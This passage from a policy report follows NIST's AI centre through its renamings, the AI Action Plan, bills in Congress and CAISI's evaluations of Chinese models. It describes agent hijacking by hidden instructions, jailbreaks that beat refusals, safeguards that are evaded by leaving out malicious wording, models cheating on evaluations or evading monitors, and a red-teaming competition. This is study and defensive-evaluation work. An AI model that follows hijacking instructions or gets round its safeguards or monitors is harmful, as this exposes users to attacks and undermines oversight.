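The fourth function is particularly relevant to loss of control. It mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, so CAISI would have clear instructions to investigate a Chinese model that concealed what it was doing. To investigate an American model that did the same without foreign involvement, staff would have to rely on the statement's introduction, which refers more generally to vulnerabilities and threats in systems developed in the United States and abroad.

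### What counts as a demonstrable risk?

Lutnick told CAISI to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement doesn't define "demonstrable", but the natural reading is a risk that someone can show evidence of now by testing an existing model. For example, evaluators can test whether a model breaks into a program with a known flaw. They can also measure uplift, the difference in results between people who attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and people who attempt it without. Both tests produce numbers that another laboratory can check.

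There are good reasons to work this way. NIST is a measurement agency, and a company will find it harder to dismiss a repeatable test than a forecast. A small office also cannot study most imaginable dangers.

But the criterion leaves out dangers that people expect only from future models. It also works badly for failures too rare to show up in a short test and for harm that builds up slowly as millions of people use a system. It seems to exclude loss of control too, since nobody can demonstrate a large-scale loss of control without causing one.

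But the same is true of a biological attack. A biosecurity test demonstrates one part of the danger, such as useful help with a laboratory procedure, and the evaluator infers the rest. Evaluators can test for loss of control in the same way, by checking in a simulation whether a model evades a monitor or ignores an instruction to stop. So the word "demonstrable" does not by itself exclude loss of control. The three examples probably matter more. "Such as" leaves the list open, but researchers would have to argue that loss of control belongs on it, which they would not have to do for cyberattacks.

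The criterion could also delay standards, which already take years to write. If CAISI waits for a danger to be demonstrated before it starts drafting, the standard may arrive several generations of models after the danger first appears.

### A trade role

Under the 2024 strategy, the institute was to support coordination with other countries. CAISI's international task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Trade negotiators do this sort of work, and it can conflict with CAISI's job of looking for faults in American products. If CAISI found a dangerous capability in an American model and a foreign regulator cited the finding in support of a new rule, CAISI would have to consider opposing a rule based on its own evidence. Lutnick did not tell the centre to hide its findings, and CAISI could decide that a particular rule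 was necessary.

"Dominance" is also a strange goal in a standards body where every country has one vote. Under Lutnick's statement, CAISI shares standards work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Announcing dominance as the goal may make that work harder, because a foreign delegate who has read about it has reason to distrust an American draft.

We can infer little from the word "dominance" about how the United States will approach frontier risks, because it could seek dominance by writing the first standard on loss of control or by preventing anyone from writing one.

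### New agreements and a new director

Lutnick's statement gave no figures for CAISI's budget or staff. The centre continued to make agreements with companies, announcing new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, called them "security testing agreements". CAISI also said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities. The 2024 agreements covered research on safety risks in general, so the new text might well be narrower, but "priorities" could equally refer to extra work on cyberattacks.

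The centre, which had an acting director in February 2026, had just appointed Chris Fall as director. When Fall announced that companies would let the government test their models, he called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". Kelly had made a similar announcement as director, but had said that safety was essential to innovation. Each chose a justification that suited the administration in office at the time.

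### The consortium loses "safety"

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute dropped the word. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium to reflect "newly expanded goals", which included promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop traced the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

NIST kept most of the sentence describing the consortium's purpose but changed the end. In the 2023 Federal Register notice, members were to develop a new measurement science to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", particularly the most capable models. In the 2026 version, the measurement science is to promote "the development and use of AI". According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may use the wording "innovative and secure development and use of AI" in public.

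As expected, "innovative and secure" replaced "safe and trustworthy". Dropping the phrase about the most capable models may matter more for frontier risks, because a consortium that aims to spread AI through the economy can spend all its time on ordinary business software without ever getting to the models that could help someone make a weapon.

The shift from safety to security is less clear in the consortium's six new task groups than in the mission statement. One group restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security and is the only one devoted to a particular frontier risk. Another works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Faulty reasoning is a safety problem that can arise without an attacker, and the group's name even includes "Bias Effects". The other four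 groups cover testing, evaluation methods, risk annotation and documentation, and the testing group will work on one of NIST's Zero Drafts. Methods from any of these groups could in principle be used in research on loss of control, but no group is devoted to that subject.

Members are unlikely to tell outsiders much about the groups' choices. The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. A company that thought its group was neglecting an important danger could not simply say so in a newspaper. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

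### From "artificial" to "super"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that the order keeps the legal definition of AI and applies it to "super intelligence", so the two terms cover the same systems. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition and any changes to existing laws.

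Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some agencies still wrote "AI". Trump defended the new term that week as "much more accurate" and added, "Sometimes it might be too super."

In an American government document, "superintelligence" may now refer to a customer-service chatbot. Developers usually reserve the word for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, and people who worry about loss of control often have such systems in mind.

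The order gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its functions in almost the same words as in June 2025. "SI" replaces "AI", and general references to NIST staff replace those to the Information Technology Laboratory. The page still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the "demonstrable risks", although AI systems changed a great deal in the intervening seventeen months, and it still includes US "dominance" of standards.

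The same page features a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. An agent can cheat on a test in ways its evaluators did not want without any attacker being involved. This topic is closer to loss of control than anything in the list of functions, so the centre's staff have evidently been able to do at least some work of this kind.

### The bills in Congress

Lutnick changed the office's name and tasks by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same. Two bills would establish a centre of this kind by law.

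Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 26 February with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would establish a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation" to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI, which standards bodies could then use. The centre's seventeen functions include work on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; synthetic content; the reliability of AI systems; and coordination with similar institutions in allied countries.

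The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a proposed replacement text dated 22 June, would rename the office the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The change was apparently unfinished, because a line at the end still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". The copy also leaves the sponsor's name blank, so it was still only a proposal at that stage.

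The House text authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, although the law would expire after five years. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms but would have no power to regulate. Companies could volunteer for classified and unclassified evaluations, and no government could use the information they provided to regulate them. The director could exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

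Neither bill lists loss of control among the centre's functions. Neither tasks the centre with securing US dominance in standards or resisting foreign regulation, so those duties would continue only as administration policy if Congress passed either text. In some ways the House bill supports safety research more than Lutnick's mandate does, despite the bill's name. It would have the centre support standards on the reliability of AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It would also require annual reports on capabilities relevant to national security, including those that the director expects AI systems "to plausibly possess in the upcoming years", so a danger would not have to be demonstrable to be included.

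## What did the AI Action Plan tell NIST to do?

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, groups the plan's actions under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In early March 2026, NIST counted 31 actions that it had to lead and 15 that it had to support, about half of the more than 90 in the plan.

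Later that month NIST (2026) reported a different figure, "over 25 actions" that named it directly. The gap probably comes from instructions that NIST carries out but that the plan addresses to the Commerce Department as a whole, such as the one on international standards bodies.

The White House calls the plan's actions "recommended", and those discussed below have no deadlines, but NIST treats them as assignments. Many have little to do with frontier risks. For example, NIST is to help courts detect deepfakes and to measure how much AI raises productivity in particular industries.

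### The AI Risk Management Framework

The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction is in the plan's section on free speech, which also says the government should buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The White House was objecting to political content, as with the consortium's new terms in March 2025.

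In January 2023, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a voluntary guide that a 2020 law required it to produce. The framework lists seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The system should work accurately and dependably, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and other shocks, protect privacy and limit harmful bias. People should also be able to find out who is responsible for it, and to understand how it works and what its outputs mean.

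The second half of the framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying a diagnostic system might make one of its doctors responsible for it (govern), work out which patients a wrong diagnosis could hurt (map), test how often the system is wrong (measure) and then restrict its use to certain cases (manage). NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the hospital has to decide that within the law.

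NIST's framework lists safety and security separately. Under security, it covers attacks such as the theft of a model. Under safety, it recommends being able to shut down or modify systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality", which is relevant to loss of control. Although the framework is voluntary, it also advises organisations to safely halt the development and use of any system that poses "catastrophic risks" until they can keep those risks under control.

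The White House did not ask NIST to remove the passages on shutdown and catastrophic risk, so they will stay if NIST follows the instruction literally. The main loss for safety would be any discussion of misinformation, a danger related to the disinformation that the United States and other governments mentioned at Bletchley.

It is unclear how much text the instruction affects. The framework's item on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" is a clear target. Its chapter on framing risk does not contain the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", but it does mention the "energy and environmental implications" of heavy computing, and NIST will have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change. The White House also did not say whether the instruction covers companion documents, such as NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI.

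### Has NIST revised it?

NIST had not released a revised framework by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan. In March it listed the revision among its future work. In August, a notice on its website above the text of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) cited the plan's instruction and described a new version as "in progress", without giving a date.

Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the 2023 version. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, in April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", meant to advise operators on managing the risks of AI. The framework still has "AI" in its name on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated the day after Trump's order on terminology.

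Deleting a few phrases should not take sixteen months. NIST may be rewriting more than the White House asked for, the revision may be a low priority, or officials may disagree about it. The version number should help settle this, since NIST uses 1.1 for a minor change and 2.0 for a major one.

A larger rewrite would put the safety passages at risk even though the plan does not mention them. It could also improve them, because the 2023 text predates most of the AI agents now in use. NIST held three workshops for the 2023 version and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It mentioned neither a draft nor a comment period in its notice about the revision, so outsiders cannot yet tell which passages are under discussion.

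### How an edit could travel abroad

The framework has no legal force in other countries, but people there use it. NIST reports that some standards refer to it explicitly. Companies, committees and governments have also produced "crosswalks", tables that match parts of one framework with parts of another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes the crosswalk with Singapore's testing framework as a guide to how adopting one framework can help users meet the criteria of the other.

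NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables for several ISO/IEC standards, including those on AI management systems (42001), risk management (23894) and impact assessment (42005). Other tables cover guidance from Singapore, Japan and South Korea. For example, the crosswalk to 42001 matches the framework's item on monitoring and periodically reviewing how an organisation manages risk with clauses on assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact. A company that has done the work for one document can use the table to see what remains for the other.

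If NIST removes a passage from its framework, no ISO/IEC text changes as a result, but the removal would have slower effects. Experts who draw on the framework for a new standard would start from the edited version, and companies that use it to prepare for an ISO/IEC audit would no longer see the removed passage. Additions would spread the same way. A good section on loss of control could reach companies in Singapore or Japan well before SC 42 agreed on anything.

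The framework also takes its definition of a safe system from an ISO/IEC technical specification, and its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD and another ISO/IEC standard. NIST can change its own text, but the international definitions would remain available to everyone else.

INCITS/AI, the committee that prepares American positions for SC 42, supplied two of the crosswalks on NIST's list. Both are dated 14 August 2025, three weeks after the plan. INCITS/AI's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025) reproduces the item on diversity, equity and inclusion. The committee was mapping the version in force and may have done the work before July, so it probably did not intend to defy the plan. Still, the crosswalk shows that a White House instruction to NIST did not immediately change what the committee published under its name.

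### Weapons, hacking and Chinese models

The plan covers frontier risks most fully in a section on national security under its third pillar. The White House warned that the most powerful systems may pose new risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise.

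The plan goes further than Lutnick's mandate by adding radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to his three examples. Its phrase "in the near future" is also a looser test than Lutnick's "demonstrable", so CAISI's staff could cite the plan to justify studying a danger that models do not yet show.

The White House also gave a strategic reason for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Loss of control is not on the list, although the same reasoning would cover it, since a tendency to evade oversight in an American model might well turn up in a foreign one a year later.

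CAISI has carried out much of this instruction. In March 2026 NIST reported that the centre was assessing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It did not mention nuclear weapons there, though the Energy Department, which has nuclear expertise, belongs to the TRAINS task force. In June, according to Nextgov, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government review models for cybersecurity and national security risks before releasing them. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

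The plan also told CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. It repeated Lutnick's instruction to look for security flaws and backdoors in adversaries' systems, and asked CAISI to help collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. By March 2026 NIST had studied models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found, among other things, that they advanced party narratives. It is reasonable for a government to examine chatbots for propaganda, but this is a different sort of problem from chatbots helping with a biological weapon, and the same small office has to work on both.

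### Attacks on AI and failures without an attacker

In the plan, "secure-by-design" AI means AI that resists hostile inputs, such as training data that an attacker has corrupted (data poisoning). The White House gave NIST and CAISI supporting roles in this area. NIST was to help the Defense Department refine its "Responsible AI" frameworks, and CAISI was to advise on an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. The July plan thus used the term "Responsible AI" even though NIST had reportedly dropped it from its consortium's list of skills in March. In related work of its own, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy in November 2026 of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, which it intends to inform other standards.

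The plan's most direct order to write new standards covers military and intelligence data centres, which must withstand attacks by the most capable hostile states. As of March 2026, NIST planned to compare existing data-centre standards with AI's needs and then draft a baseline standard with optional higher security levels.

The White House listed its instruction on incident response under security, but the instruction also led NIST to work on safety. The White House wanted preparations that would limit the harm to critical services "if systems fail", and systems can fail without being attacked. It told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on the subject in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers cyberattacks on AI systems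 as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". In October NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice for developers whose agents do not act as intended or authorised.

The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in its section on research. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asked DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, AI control systems, and robustness against attack. The reason it gave was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. Researchers often use "AI control" for methods that keep a model within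 limits even if it is working against its operators, but the White House did not define the term.

That is still a reason to study loss of control, because commanders have as much cause as anyone to worry about a system that doesn't follow orders. Researchers could do serious safety work under this instruction without using the word "safety".

There is less evidence that NIST has acted on the research programme. NIST's March 2026 update listed ten of the plan's instructions alongside its own work and left the programme out. That omission is weak evidence of inaction, because the update also left out incident response, and NIST held a workshop on that subject seven weeks later. DARPA leads the programme in any case. NIST also says interpretability needs "significant foundational work" before anyone can standardise it, so an early international standard is unlikely whatever the programme achieves.

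Testing methods are much closer to becoming standards. The White House told NIST to support the science of evaluating AI and to publish guidelines for federal agencies. It did not tie either task to a particular danger. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method that organisations can use to design their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported.

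| Instruction | Risk it concerns | Domestic or international? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three subjects from the AI Risk Management Framework | Misinformation; no weapons, cyber or control risk | Domestic, with possible effects abroad | Unfinished; the 2023 version still stands |
| Evaluate frontier models | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Domestic | Under way; draft on measuring uplift out for comment |
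| Examine Chinese and other adversaries' models | Propaganda, censorship, backdoors, security flaws | Domestic tests of foreign systems | Under way; work on DeepSeek completed |
| Help make AI secure by design | Attacks on AI systems | Domestic | Related NIST taxonomy in draft |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | Attacks by hostile states | Domestic | Planned in March 2026 |
| Bring AI into incident response | Attacks and failures | Domestic | Workshop report and voluntary practices published; update of NIST's general guidelines still to come |
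| Research interpretability, control and robustness | Unpredictable behaviour, attacks | Domestic | Absent from NIST's March 2026 update; DARPA leads |
| Advocate American approaches in international bodies | No frontier risk named | International | Continuing; NIST links its Zero Drafts to it |

### The passage on international bodies

The instruction to American delegations appears under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The White House lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, among the bodies that have proposed frameworks or strategies for AI. It does not name ISO or IEC. It complains that too many of these efforts have favoured "burdensome regulations", promoted vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for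 facial recognition and surveillance.

The plan tells the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to push hard for ways of governing AI that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST used almost the same words in February 2026 to explain why CAISI took part in the international testing network, so the plan's language had reached technical work within seven months.

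In the passage, the White House objected to "too many" of the existing international efforts to govern AI and told its officials to promote better ones. Nextgov interpreted this more broadly, as opposition to any AI governance framework from an international body. The passage is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's total rejection of global governance in New Delhi. In a presentation to people interested in standards work, NIST quoted the support for cooperation among like-minded nations and the instruction to advocate, but left out the complaints. Perhaps the slide lacked space, though the complaints would also have been a poor way to recruit allies.

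The passage names no frontier risks. The only uses of AI it mentions are facial recognition and surveillance, which threaten people's privacy and freedom rather than their lives. The White House knew about the other dangers, because it listed weapons and cyberattacks a few pages later, in the same pillar. It told CAISI to test for those dangers at home and gave the delegations an argument about values and regulation.

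The plan therefore allows American experts in SC 42 to raise biological weapons or loss of control, but does not direct them to. If they do raise such a risk, the decision probably came from NIST's staff or from a company. Their silence would not show that the White House wanted them to stay silent.

In practice, however, the passage favors experts who want to block a clause over those who want to add one. An expert can object to a clause by calling it burdensome and quoting the plan, while its proponent has to construct an argument. A requirement to halt development when a risk is catastrophic would be easy to oppose this way, even though NIST's own framework recommends halting. The plan offers proponents some support, since it attributes slow adoption of AI partly to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". On that view, a good standard for frontier risks would promote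 innovation. But the remark is about sectors such as healthcare and appears in a different pillar, and few delegates are likely to look for it.

The plan treats frontier risks as a domestic matter, except for biosecurity. The White House wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen both the sequences and the customers, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen. It also called it "essential to work with allies and partners to ensure international adoption" of such measures as they mature. These controls apply to DNA suppliers rather than to AI models. In the plan, the White House did not say whether allies should adopt them through a standard, a law or a bilateral agreement, and it did not ask NIST to take them to a standards body.

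American security requirements could also spread through exports. The White House wants to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models, applications and standards, through deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A country that bought such a package would be accepting American rules without an ISO vote.

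## Which frontier risks has NIST tested and written about since?

CAISI has tested AI models mainly for their ability to hack. Between June 2025 and November 2026 it published six evaluations of particular models, all of which cover cyberattacks. Two also cover the hijacking of AI agents, two cover political influence and one covers biological misuse. All six evaluate Chinese models and use American models for comparison. The best American models were better at hacking than the Chinese ones.

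### What CAISI has published, by risk

This count comes from NIST's list of CAISI's output, plus an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking that is missing from the list. It includes only results that CAISI presented as main findings.

| Risk | Evaluations with a main finding on it, out of six | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack capability | 6 | None on this risk alone |
| Hijacking of AI agents | 2 | Analysis of a hacking competition; draft taxonomy of attacks |
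| Political influence | 2 | None |
| Biological misuse | 1 | Consortium task group on chemical and biological security |
| Chemical weapons | 0 | The same task group |
| Backdoors | 0 | None |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 0 | None |

The 2024 agenda covered more risks than NIST has tested or written about since. Three subjects on the TRAINS task force's list have no new evaluation or guidance of their own: chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear security, and conventional military capabilities. Synthetic content, which the international testing network discussed at its first meeting, has none either. For critical infrastructure, NIST has published a concept note for operators but no tests of models.

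These gaps are weak evidence that nobody is working on the missing subjects. NIST said in March 2026 that CAISI was assessing chemical as well as biological capabilities, and a government has good reason not to publish which questions about nerve agents a model answers well. The gaps matter more for standards, because a committee cannot adopt a test it has never seen. The United States can therefore currently offer SC 42 much more on hacking than on chemical weapons.

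### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

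The American lead was uneven in the scores that CAISI republished in December. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, the best American model led by about one point.

CAISI also attacked the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker instead of its user. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

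The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST's summary gives both percentages. A company choosing a model would want to know whether a factor of twelve means 1% versus 12% or 8% versus 96%.

The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI counted only Chinese party narratives, as the AI Action Plan had asked, and not American propaganda, so the result measures the Chinese government's influence rather than political bias in general.

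Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did the same work as the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower cost on average. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said CAISI's report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only three models from one company. Some of its later results on Chinese models were better.

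In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so most foreign users would have seen little of this influence. CAISI's main findings in 2026 left out political influence, as the centre concentrated on hacking and on how far Chinese models were behind.

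### Measuring a lag in months

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

To combine the scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

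p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then checked when American models had reached V4 Pro's ability. On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

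The eight-month figure summarizes V4 Pro's general ability reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is because it combines results from five fields. CAISI weighted the fields equally, so hacking accounts for only a fifth of the overall score. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved only 32% of the hacking problems, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The 32% is an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on some of the problems and inferred its score on the rest.

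DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag, with V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. CAISI also used two private sets of tasks, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

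V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, a reversal of the 2025 result. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that CAISI considered similar enough in price and ability to compare. The cost result was awkward for a department that wants American AI to dominate, so its publication is some evidence that CAISI's staff report what they measure.

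### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI examined misuse more closely in its work on Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model mainly with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

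To test hacking, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 possible milestones, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Based on several benchmarks, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

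The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion with its own tests. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI also checked whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. It sent the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve writing working attacks without any stated bad intent. The safeguards seem to respond less to the activity itself than to malicious wording, which a competent criminal can leave out.

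The biological test was narrower, because CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right. A confident but useless answer would count as a failure of the safeguards just as a correct one would. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. This is some evidence of how cautious Z.ai was, but not of whether GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a pathogen.

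GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in any of CAISI's test scenarios, which hid the attack instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 were evidently not typical of all Chinese models.

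In its tests of safeguards, CAISI left the American companies' additional filters on but ran GLM-5.2 without any, because someone running their own copy would have none. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but it cannot show which company did better at training its model to refuse. Someone with a downloaded copy can also remove the refusals, so CAISI's results understate how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse.

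Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was built on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. Two months of further training was therefore apparently enough to worry the company.

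CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became public. It rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and so has an interest in that comparison, but its result is consistent with what CAISI had found for GLM-5.2. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 scores as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

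### The joint test with Britain

For Kimi K3, the American and British institutes managed to publish before the weights came out. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark six days earlier, so differences of a few points may come from how an evaluator sets up the test. The more serious difference was that the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

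The institutes also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal.

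Both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by then, but they could still agree on a detailed test of a dangerous ability. Hacking is the easiest subject for them to cooperate on, because it counts as a frontier risk whether the work is called safety or security.

They had also worked together on hijacking, with several AI companies and Gray Swan, which runs hacking competitions. More than 400 people tried to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in over 250,000 attempts, they succeeded against every model at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round, so an evaluator could save effort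 by developing attacks against a resistant model first.

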